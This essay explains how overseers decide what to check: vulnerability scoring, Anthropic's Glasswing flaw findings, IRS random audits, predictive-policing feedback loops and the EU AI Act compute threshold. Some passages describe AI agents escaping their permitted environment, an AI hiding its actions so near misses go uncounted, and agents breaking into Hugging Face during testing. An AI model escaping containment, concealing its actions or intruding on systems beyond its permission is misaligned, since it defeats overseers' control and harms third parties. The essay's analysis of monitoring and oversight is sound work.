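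Empirical Security builds the model and sells services based on it, so it has a financial interest in good results. Its announcement doesn't translate the new score into effort and coverage, but its earlier *Introducing EPSS v4* did so for that version. Fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more took 50.7% effort and gave 74.6% coverage, with about 6% efficiency. Using EPSS gave roughly the same coverage for 6% effort, with 47% efficiency. These figures are close to the 2022 result, so the advantage has lasted.

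### What happened when AI found flaws in bulk

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the company and about 50 partners had already found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic also scanned open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) shows how far those findings had got by 2 November:

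| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

In May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* showed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches (Coopersmith, 2026). Over the next five months or so, Anthropic reported 3,491 more flaws and maintainers patched 532. The number of unpatched flaws nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the list even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The actual backlog is probably somewhat smaller, since Anthropic may not notice every patch and some reports don't need one.

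Anthropic says that people's capacity to check, report and fix flaws is now the constraint, and some maintainers have asked it to slow down. A maintainer who already has dozens of flaws waiting gains little from another hour spent finding more, but could gain a lot from an hour spent writing a patch. Anthropic has sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without outside review, sometimes because the maintainers asked for this. Skipping the review gets reports out faster but leaves more of the checking to the maintainers.

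Claude's severity ratings are of limited help in deciding what to fix first, because Claude rates so many flaws high or critical. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Selection may explain part of the gap. Anthropic prioritizes reporting severe flaws, so maintainers are more likely to receive flaws that Claude has overrated than flaws it has underrated.

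People also disagree about how many findings are real. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of those they reviewed. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of the 45 reports he received and concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities. As a single project, curl may not be typical. The two counts also use different definitions, because Anthropic's includes real bugs that someone had already reported or that the maintainer is unlikely to fix.

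Garrity, who works for a company that sells data for ranking flaws, objects that attackers are exploiting almost none of the flaws that Glasswing found. That is weak evidence that the flaws were unimportant. Defenders look for flaws early to fix them before attackers find them, and neither a harmless flaw nor a dangerous one fixed in time would appear in a record of attacks.

### A database that stopped analysing everything

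The surge also affected the information people use to rank flaws. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database, whose analysts used to add details such as severity scores and lists of affected products to every CVE. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST (2026) reports that its staff analysed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still could not clear a backlog dating from early 2024.

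Since 15 April 2026, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026), NIST has given priority to flaws that attackers are known to exploit, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in software that NIST considers critical. NIST still lists other flaws in its database but has not scheduled them for analysis. It acknowledges that its criteria may miss some flaws with a large impact, so anyone can email to request analysis of a particular CVE. This is an easy way to catch mistakes, but it works only for flaws that somebody outside NIST has already noticed.

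NIST's triage can make other organisations' rankings worse, because the entries it leaves unanalysed lack details that those rankings use. The third version of EPSS, for example, took 1,299 of its 1,477 variables from NIST's National Vulnerability Database. That number overstates their importance, since most of them only identified the software's maker, and the fourth version can use another source when NIST's details are missing.

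False reports create a different problem. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) describes an investigation by the software company JFrog into 55 CVEs from a single source. AI had invented 54 of them, yet they reached the national database, and one had a severity score of 10 out of 10. A severity score measures how bad a flaw would be if it existed, so someone has to confirm that the flaw exists before using the score to prioritize it.

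### Reporting and scoring flaws in AI models

Flaws in AI models include unsafe behaviour as well as security holes, and the system for reporting them is much less developed than the one for software. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes three changes. Researchers would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules when testing models. Developers would accept reports about a broad range of flaws and give legal protection to people who look for them in good faith. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect, because the same flaw often appears in several companies' models.

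Some developers already accept outside reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, for example, promises to evaluate potential vulnerabilities promptly. But a researcher who suspects a flaw affects four companies would have to contact all four, and each might spend hours confirming the same flaw. With a shared identifier like a CVE number, one company could check the flaw and the others could start from its result.

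Flaws in AI models are harder to score. CVSS measures damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a flaw that affects none of them scores zero. A chatbot that encourages a user's delusions may leak no data and damage no system, so this flaw would score zero even if it harmed the user. Many model flaws also appear only some of the time. A useful report would give the model's version and the number of attempts that produced the behaviour, since a flaw that appears in 3 out of 100 attempts needs a different response from one that appears in 97 out of 100.

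A decision tree like SSVC would be easier to adapt than a numerical score. Its branches could depend on whether the behaviour has already harmed anyone, whether the public can use the model, how reliably the behaviour occurs and whether the harm is reversible. Each path would lead to an action, such as restricting the model today, correcting it before the next release or only recording the report.

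### Learning from harm that has not happened

EPSS can learn because attackers supply new examples every day. The same method could work for common forms of AI misuse. AI developers' logs contain many attempts to get around safeguards, so a model could learn to predict which newly reported flaws people will use in the next month. Developers would probably have to pool their records, as the four sensor organisations did for EPSS.

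For the gravest harms, such as an irreversible loss of control, there are no past cases to pool. A model trained on no cases would learn to predict that the harm never happens, and it would be correct in every test so far. Its coverage would be undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing zero by zero.

A clean record provides some information about risk. If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its probability per trial is below about 3/n. A thousand deployments without a catastrophe would therefore suggest a risk below about 0.3% per deployment, which is still far too high to be reassuring. The calculation also assumes that future systems will resemble past ones, which is doubtful when each new model is more capable than the last.

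*Near misses*, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, may supply part of the missing record. Analysts can split the estimate into two parts:

expected catastrophes per year = near misses per year × chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe

Investigators can count near misses, and each one shows which safeguards failed and which worked. Suppose an AI agent escapes its permitted environment 20 times a year, and two further safeguards each fail 5% of the time. If the safeguards fail independently, both will fail in one escape out of 400, or about once every 20 years. If they always fail together, both will fail about once a year. The number of near misses alone therefore can't show how often both will fail. That also depends on whether the safeguards share a weakness, which investigators might learn by examining each near miss closely.

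Outsiders can count near misses only if companies disclose them, and the EU's AI Act does not require companies to do so. A low count can also be misleading, because an AI system that hid its actions well would produce few known near misses. A team that ranked dangers by how many near misses were known would spend almost no time looking for such a system.

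## Tax audits and the case for random checks

A team that ranks dangers by the cases it already knows about needs a way to find out what it is missing. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) partly solves this problem by auditing some tax returns at random. It chooses most audits because a return looks suspicious, but it also runs a smaller programme of these *random checks*. They usually recover less money than targeted audits, but they show how much evasion there is among people nobody suspected.

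The IRS can audit very few returns. In the 2025 financial year, according to the IRS, it processed 271.4 million returns and other forms and closed 497,621 audits, or about one audit for every 545 forms. It now has fewer auditors. About a third of its revenue agents left between January 2025 and January 2026, according to the *Snapshot Report* by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026) describes the effect on audit revenue.

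### A score and a lottery

The IRS picks most returns for audit because it expects to find unpaid tax. One of its tools is the Discriminant Function System (DIF), a formula that scores each return by how likely an audit is to change the tax bill significantly. Returns with higher scores are more likely to be audited. In some programmes, examiners then read the top-ranked returns and decide which entries to question. The IRS keeps the formula's details secret so that people can't adjust their returns to avoid an audit.

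The IRS runs its random audits through the National Research Program. Staff sort all returns into groups by income and tax credits claimed, and draw some at random from each group. Examiners check these returns almost line by line, whereas an ordinary audit covers only a few issues. The results help the IRS estimate the *tax gap*, the difference between what people owe and what they pay, which one estimate put at $441 billion a year.

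The IRS also uses data from the random audits, not the targeted ones, to train the DIF score. TIGTA (2009) found that targeted audits were becoming more productive after the IRS updated its formulas with results from random ones. Random audits therefore recover some of their cost later by improving targeting.

A random sample is useful only if nobody can interfere with the draw. TIGTA's *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022) describes how the inspector general's staff confirmed that the IRS had drawn its returns for 2017 and 2019 at random.

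The programme has shrunk from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to about 14,000 a year in the early 2010s and 4,000 for 2021, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office. For 2021, the IRS drew only 1,500 returns at random, giving every return a chance of selection. It chose the other 2,500 because an AI model predicted a large change in tax. A sample's margin of error shrinks with the square root of its size, so going from 14,000 random returns to 1,500 would roughly triple the margin, unless the new way of grouping returns offsets some of the increase.

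### Recovering money and measuring what is missing

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether a single set of audits could both recover money and estimate the underpayment among all taxpayers. They treated the randomly audited returns from 2006 to 2014 as if they were the whole population, because each one had a known audit result.

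In each simulated year, a program chose 600 returns to audit from more than 10,000. It learned the results after a delay and used them to improve its later choices. It also had to estimate the average underpayment across all the returns, including those it had not chosen. The researchers ran each method on 20 subsets of the data.

The simplest method, which the researchers call greedy, always takes the returns with the largest predicted underpayment. Their own method, *adaptive bin sampling*, sorts returns into groups by predicted underpayment and then draws at random, with more draws from the riskier groups. Because each return's chance of selection is known, dividing each result by that chance corrects for the uneven draw. A return with a 1 in 10 chance counts as ten returns, and one with a 1 in 2 chance counts as two. Statisticians call this Horvitz-Thompson estimation.

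| Method | Unpaid tax found | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Greedy, with a tenth of choices random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Bias is how far the estimate was from the truth on average, and spread is its standard deviation across runs. The three targeted methods each found more than three times as much unpaid tax as random selection, and the differences among them may be due to chance. Random audits also placed the greatest burden on honest people, since more than half of those audits changed the tax bill by less than $200.

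Adaptive bin sampling almost eliminated the bias, but its estimates varied so much that a single one was likely to be further from the truth than a greedy one. Combining bias and spread gives a typical error of about 31% for adaptive bin sampling and 19% for greedy choice. Henderson and colleagues still consider an unbiased method necessary for many public uses. Averaging many unbiased estimates tends to cancel out their errors, but it does not remove greedy choice's 16% bias. The researchers could detect that bias because they had the results for every return, but an agency that made only greedy choices would not know it was there.

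A simpler option for an agency that can tolerate some bias is to make a tenth of its choices at random. Doing so cut the bias by more than half, lowered the typical error to about 10% and reduced the money found by at most about 5%.

### What the IRS was looking for

Random audits can also show what the IRS would find if it looked for something else, which targeted audits can't do because they cover only the people it chose to check.

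*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers inferred it from names and neighbourhoods. The gap was largest among people who claimed the earned income tax credit, a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. Heavy auditing of this credit began with a 1997 political deal in which the Clinton administration preserved the credit's funding in exchange for stricter enforcement.

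The researchers then used data from nearly 72,000 random audits to simulate different ways of choosing whom to audit among people who claimed the credit, keeping the total number of audits the same.

| How returns were chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS audits, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaim of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest predicted underpayment of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |

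Changing the objective reversed the gap. The main IRS programme for auditing these claimants looks for people who claim credits they aren't entitled to, often because they have wrongly claimed a child. This mistake was more common on Black taxpayers' returns, at about 27% against 16%. Elzayn and colleagues suggest this is partly because a rule stops people from claiming an unmarried partner's child, even if they help support the child. But hidden business income, unlike a credit, has no maximum value. The people who hid the most were disproportionately not Black, and a programme that looks mainly for overclaimed credits gives them too little priority.

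Returns with the largest predicted underpayment of any kind averaged $10,164 in unreported tax, compared with $5,952 for returns with the largest predicted overclaim of credits. The first group was also much more expensive to audit, because 93% of its returns had substantial business income, compared with 3% in the second group. An audit cost the IRS about $370 for a return with substantial business income and $23 for one without. By a rough calculation, the IRS would find about $30 of unreported tax for each dollar it spent auditing the first group and up to $180 for each dollar it spent auditing the second.

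The better objective therefore depends on what is scarce. If the IRS can do only a fixed number of audits, it recovers more by looking for underpayment of any kind. If examiners' time is the limit, the credit audits look better, at least until the IRS runs out of highly suspicious claims. But Elzayn and colleagues point out that an agency avoiding expensive audits may also avoid the people most likely to fight back.

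### When records come only from places someone checked

The DIF score is trained on random audits, so the IRS's earlier suspicions don't distort its training data. Other IRS audit planning is less protected from this distortion. When someone doesn't answer an audit letter, the IRS generally disallows the claim, so an unanswered letter can look like a successful audit. GAO warned that an IRS division that uses past results to plan new audits could therefore keep selecting the kinds of returns whose filers don't reply, instead of those with confirmed errors.

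Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, used an urn of coloured balls to model this kind of feedback. A police officer visits one of two areas each day. Red balls stand for crimes recorded in area A and black balls for crimes recorded in area B. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and goes to the area of that colour. An officer who finds a crime there adds another ball of the same colour. Nobody records anything in the other area that day.

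Suppose both areas have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. Area A's share of the visits eventually settles at a level that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. In one case out of five, one area ends up with more than 90% of the visits because of early luck. The officer's records then seem to confirm that this area has far more crime.

If the rates differ even slightly, the area with the higher rate eventually receives almost all the visits. Ensign and colleagues give the example of rates of 10% and 11%, where visits in proportion to crime would be split 48% to 52%. But the shift could take a very long time. If the two areas began with equal records, the higher-rate area's records would have to grow by a factor of about 10²² before the other area's share of visits fell to 1%. With rates of 10% and 20%, they would have to grow by a factor of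 about 10,000.

The shift is faster if old records expire. In a simulation based on estimated drug use in Oakland, California, each record had a 1% chance of disappearing every day. Within 1,000 days, the officer was going almost exclusively to one of the two areas, although it had only 57% of the crime.

Reports from residents help because they come from both areas, wherever the officer goes. If the rates are 10% and 20% and residents' reports make up half the weight of the data, the quieter area ends up with 27% of the visits instead of 33%. But this assumes that residents report crimes at the true rate. People who give up when nobody responds would report fewer.

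Ensign and colleagues correct for uneven visits by discarding records from each area in proportion to how often the officer goes there. Suppose the officer spends 900 days in area A and 100 in area B, and finds a crime on 10% of days in each. The records show 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Discarding 90% of A's records and 10% of B's leaves nine for each, which reflects the equal rates. One could also keep every record and give less weight to those from places the officer visits often, as Henderson and colleagues did with audits.

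In the simulations, the correction brought each area's share of visits close to its true share of crime. But it assumes that an officer is equally good at finding crime in both areas, and it can't recover information about a place that nobody visits. A monitoring team that uses the correction still has to make some checks where it expects to find nothing.

### What 300 clean checks can show

Random checks are good at measuring common problems. Suppose that a quarter of claims for the earned income tax credit are wrong, which is close to official estimates of the share of money paid in error. A simple random sample of 2,500 claims would measure this rate to within about 1.7 percentage points, and a sample of 500 to within about 3.8. GAO reports that the IRS's random programme now includes fewer than 500 of these claims a year, down from more than 2,500. Government guidance from 2018 asked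 for a margin of error of 3 points or less, so on this simple calculation the smaller sample would be too small.

Rare problems are much harder to measure. If the true rate is p, the chance that n random items are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The 3/n rule for clean records comes from this calculation. A team that checks 300 random items and finds nothing can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. To lower that limit to one in a million, the base rate in the invented example of dangerous AI sessions, the team would need to check about 3 million random items and find nothing.

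Sampling high-stakes groups more heavily makes better use of a small number of checks. Suppose that 1% of items could cause very serious harm. A simple random sample of 300 would include about three of them, and even if all three were clean, the problem rate in that group could still be as high as 63%. If the team instead checked 200 high-stakes items and 100 others, and all were clean, the upper limits on the problem rate would be about 1.5% for the high-stakes group and 3% for the rest. The team would learn far more about the high-stakes items, at the expense of some precision about ordinary ones. It could still estimate the overall rate by weighting each group by its size.

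All these limits hold only if checkers recognise every problem in the items they check. According to GAO, IRS examiners miss some underreporting even in line-by-line audits, so the IRS raises its estimate of individual underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion. If reviewers miss half of all problems, the limit after n clean items doubles to 6/n, and a team needs 600 clean items to bring it down to 1%.

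More checks may not help if the reviewers lack the right expertise. In an IRS pilot, specialists in wealthy taxpayers and the examiners who normally do the random audits both looked at returns from people with incomes above $30 million, and the two groups generally identified different potential problems.

### AI supervision of 9,000 financial firms

Some regulators hope that AI will let them check much more. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, the chief executive of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, described plans to explore AI agents as a "first responder" for monitoring wholesale markets. The FCA receives a billion rows of data a day. *The Mills Review*, a review for the FCA, describes AI tools for detecting emerging risks across the financial system as a necessity.

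According to the National Law Review, the agent will supervise about 9,000 small firms that report wholesale market transactions, freeing staff for more complex work. The FCA is also building AI tools to oversee the 60,000 legal and accounting firms that will come under its anti-money-laundering supervision in 2028.

An agent that reads every firm's data could find patterns that staff would never have time to look for. If staff follow up only on the firms it ranks as risky, though, they will discover its false alarms but not the risky firms it missed. The IRS has the same problem with its AI tools for tax compliance and fraud. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that most of them give a risk score or recommend a case, and an official then decides whether to pursue it. IRS officials told GAO that staff cuts will mean fewer audits, and so less data for retraining the models when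 tax laws change.

The National Law Review's account of the FCA's plans mentions no check on firms that the AI ranks low, though the FCA has said that its people will remain at the heart of decision-making. Supervisors could examine a random sample of those firms each year, with extra checks on the ones that could do the most damage. If they examined 300 of 9,000 low-ranked firms and found nothing wrong, there could still be about 90 firms with serious problems. With 60,000 low-ranked firms, the same result could miss about 600. Supervisors should make these checks without seeing the AI's ranking, since they might look less carefully at a firm if they knew its score was low.

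## The European Union's computing threshold for AI models

The European Union identifies risky AI models mainly by how much computation developers use to train them. The threshold applies to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, like the models behind ChatGPT. If a developer uses more than 10²⁵ operations (ten trillion trillion steps of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers) to train one, the AI Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act then classifies it as posing *systemic risk*, which includes large-scale harm from cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control.

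### What happens above the line

A developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, estimates that a developer usually knows one to three weeks before the main training begins that a model will exceed the threshold. The notice can therefore arrive before there is a model to examine, when supervisors can't learn much about its risks but can set aside time to test it later.

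A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, or that the model has them but poses no systemic risk, according to *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers*, a guide by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) likewise argues that high-impact capabilities are necessary for the classification but not sufficient. If so, supervisors may have to judge what a model could do to society as well as how capable it is, which takes far longer than checking its training compute against the threshold.

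The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The criteria include the model's number of *parameters* (the values that training adjusts), the size of its training data and its number of registered users. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes ESM3 as a candidate. This biology model was trained with about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold, but the paper argues that it could help with some of the stages leading to a biological threat.

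### Sixty experts who can raise an alert

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a *qualified alert* from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

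*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the panel, 31 members if all 60 seats are filled, to approve an alert. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, then has two weeks to close the alert or start using its powers. The two weeks begin only when the alert is complete, and the office can ask for more information first.

Panel members can prepare an alert on their own initiative, but the regulation provides pay only for work the AI Office requests. They need the support of a third of the panel to obtain a developer's confidential documents, and the office can still refuse. An expert who noticed something worrying about a small model would probably have to start unpaid, with public information, and then persuade 30 colleagues.

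This high bar protects companies from careless accusations and the AI Office from false alarms. But Grabo found that the most accurate judgements in a crisis often came from a minority, and here a minority can't send an alert. If three members request a hearing to gather evidence, though, the chair can ask for one.

The experts took up their posts in June 2026. On 9 October they held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. The European Commission's description of the panel, updated on 5 November, mentions no qualified alert, and the Commission does not appear to have announced any designation of a model below the threshold. The panel could have sent an alert privately, because the regulation doesn't list alerts among the documents the panel must publish.

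### Thirty-six people and an unknown number of models

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, test models, order developers to reduce risks, impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover and have a model withdrawn from the market. The European Commission says it prefers to start with informal talks with developers and plans to use these powers where talks are not enough.

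The European Commission first used its investigatory powers under the AI Act in late August, when it sent formal questions to more than 30 companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One asked an undisclosed group of developers about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined the informal talks. The second set probably took little time to prepare because missing summaries are easy to spot, but a missing summary is weak evidence that a model is dangerous.

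The unit that handles the most advanced models had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A New York Times report from late September put the number at about 40 (cited in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The AI Office as a whole was getting 38 more people (Financial Express, *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*). A July amendment to the Act also put the office in charge of certain AI systems on very large platforms and search engines (Mondaq, *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*), so some of the new staff may have other work. Eight think tanks have asked for 160 enforcement staff by 2030 (AI Founders, 2026, *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků*).

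Whether 36 people are enough depends on how many models cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues' projections for three dates up to August 2026 range from 25 models to 2,007. If each person works 1,600 hours a year and only examines models, they would have about 2,300 hours per model at the lowest estimate and 29 at the highest. One examination might cover several closely related models.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for firm enforcement, thinks regulators should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, without waiting for a major incident (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). This makes sense if those companies' models could do the most harm, but it leaves regulators even less time for a smaller model like ESM3.

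Supervisors can also lack clear authority over an incident even when they are watching the right company. OpenAI was testing its agents when they broke into Hugging Face in July. The New York Times report that Uuk summarises called the case murky because the Act generally exempts testing before release. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their summer incidents before making them public, but officials described these briefings as voluntary.

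### How to estimate a model's training

Anyone who knows two facts about a model can estimate its position relative to the threshold:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters, which gives the factor of six.

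DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

This is about a third of the threshold. The model has 671 billion parameters in total but uses only a small share of them for each token. Mistakenly putting the total into the formula would give about 6 × 10²⁵, well above the threshold.

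The formula is accurate enough for most cases. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, while a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵. Supervisors can also check a developer's figure by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the share of that speed the chips achieved. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods differ by at most a factor of two. Even twice the estimate for DeepSeek-V3 would be below the threshold, but a model estimated at 7 × 10²⁴ could be on either side.

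The second method can also be used to estimate how long it would take to reach the threshold. A leading chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would reach 10²⁵ operations in about three days. A cluster of 2,048 chips, the number DeepSeek used, would need nearly five months.

### A cheap first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use training computation as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look. Heim also co-wrote the Commission study, which gives several reasons for this approach. More computation has generally produced more capable models. Developers can estimate the amount before training starts, and outsiders can partly verify it without seeing a company's secrets. Large training runs are also expensive, so the rule mostly affects companies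 that can afford to comply.

A filter like this takes almost no staff time, so supervisors can spend their time on the models it selects. Capability tests give a more direct indication of risk, but they require a finished model and skilled people to run them.

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued against such thresholds in the same year. One objection is that better methods let developers get the same capability from less computation, and Erben and colleagues give DeepSeek-V3 as an example. Developers can also use *distillation*, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one and gives it some of the large model's ability at much lower cost. Newer *reasoning models* gain ability by doing more computation when they answer a question. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that the threshold may miss this source of capability unless regulators stretch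 the Act's wording about computation "used for training".

CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, adds the legal objection that a threshold based on one technical quantity departs from the Act's original approach, which was to regulate how people use AI, whatever the technology behind it. Such a threshold also depends on developers continuing to build models in much the same way.

Defenders can reasonably answer that the largest developers' newest models still exceed the threshold, because these companies have tended to use more efficient training to build more capable models instead of spending less. Erben and colleagues saw no sign in 2025 that improvements requiring little computation had broken the link between computation and capability, though they said that such a break would make the threshold useless for preventing harm. They also recommend counting all the computation that directly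 contributes to training, which could include computation by other models. This is hard to do when a developer distills another company's model over the internet, because the developer can't measure the computation on that company's machines.

The answer is weaker for other developers. If a small company can build a model for a tenth of what it used to cost, it may stop there rather than train a larger one, and supervisors will receive no notice. Defenders then have to rely on the Commission's power to designate smaller models, which works only if someone notices those models.

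### Too low and too high at once

The threshold is a proxy for risk, and the law keeps it fixed while its relationship to risk changes. As an invented example, suppose the largest training run in year 0 uses 10²⁵ operations and the size of the largest run quadruples every year, the lower end of the growth that Erben and colleagues report for 2018 to 2024. Suppose also that the computation needed to match the best model of year 0 halves every year.

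| Year | Largest training run | Needed to match the best model of year 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.25 × 10²⁴ |

By year 3, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations exceeds the threshold, although the largest model used 32 times as many. Supervisors may spend hours on it that could go to far more capable models. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ operations falls below the threshold, even though it is more capable than any model that existed when lawmakers set the threshold.

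The threshold's purpose therefore determines whether the Commission should raise or lower it. If supervisors want to see what the newest models can do, the Commission should raise it as training runs grow. Examining every model with a certain dangerous ability would instead require lowering it as training becomes more efficient, and accepting a much longer list of models. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold, but a model that can help someone make a biological weapon remains dangerous after larger models appear.

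Israeli analysts made a similar mistake in 1973 when they kept watching for the bombers Sadat had once wanted, after he had changed his plan. A fixed proxy can go wrong without anyone noticing, because supervisors still receive notifications and have models to examine.

### Dates for review

The EU AI Act's *Recital 111* describes the threshold as an initial one, to be adjusted over time and supplemented with measures of capability. The binding text, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, but sets no date. The threshold stayed at 10²⁵ when the EU amended other parts of the Act in July 2026.

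The Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's science service, published six outside studies on how to classify models. In one of them, Erben and colleagues advise raising the threshold to 10²⁶ so that supervisors can concentrate on perhaps the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also propose reviewing the threshold twice a year, considering how many models it captures, how much recent models have improved and how much more efficient training has become. But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

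There is a reasonable case for changing the threshold slowly, because a company that plans a training run months ahead needs to know which rules will apply. That would be harder if the number changed every six months. Erben and colleagues suggest making changes more predictable by tying the threshold to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its size. In the table, this would raise the threshold to 6.4 × 10²⁵ by year 3. The Commission could announce each new figure well in advance and use the formula automatically if it missed a review. This would stop the list from filling with older models, but it would not catch small models with dangerous abilities.

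### More criteria and a way to find exceptions

Other criteria could catch some of those small models. One study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining scores from several standard tests, including mathematics, science and programming tests, into one measure of capability. Another, by Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez (2025), proposes a trigger based on a model's *reach*, which developers would report once they passed a certain size.

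Each measure has weaknesses. A test stops distinguishing between models once most of them get nearly everything right, so it also needs to be replaced regularly. General tests may miss a specialised ability like ESM3's. A model's reach becomes known only after release, and a model with few users can still be dangerous if one of them wants to make a weapon.

Using several criteria also creates more work. Suppose 20 of 200 new models pose systemic risk, and the computing threshold selects 40 models, including 14 of the risky ones. If supervisors add a capability test that selects 15 more, including 4 risky ones, recall rises from 70% to 90%. Precision falls slightly, from 35% to 33%, but supervisors have 38% more models to examine. If they instead required a model to meet both criteria, the list would be shorter but would leave out more risky models.

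The qualified alert allows for exceptions that no formula covers, but it depends on what the experts notice, and they are most likely to notice models that are already well known. The AI Office could add random checks, as the IRS does with tax returns. If it tested 30 randomly chosen models from below the threshold and found none with high-impact capabilities, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of such models had them. That limit is loose, but it would give each review some evidence about the models below the threshold.

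### Harm from several systems at once

The threshold applies to one model at a time, and the EU's draft guidance on reporting incidents has a similar limitation. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) criticised the draft's assumption that each serious incident is caused by one system and one event. The guidance covers high-risk systems, such as those that run critical infrastructure, and is separate from the requirement that developers of the largest models report incidents.

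They give the example of petrol stations in Germany, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without any agreement between the companies. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, automated trading systems interacted in a similar way, and the value of shares fell by nearly a trillion dollars within minutes. An investigator could examine each program separately and find that it worked as its designers intended.

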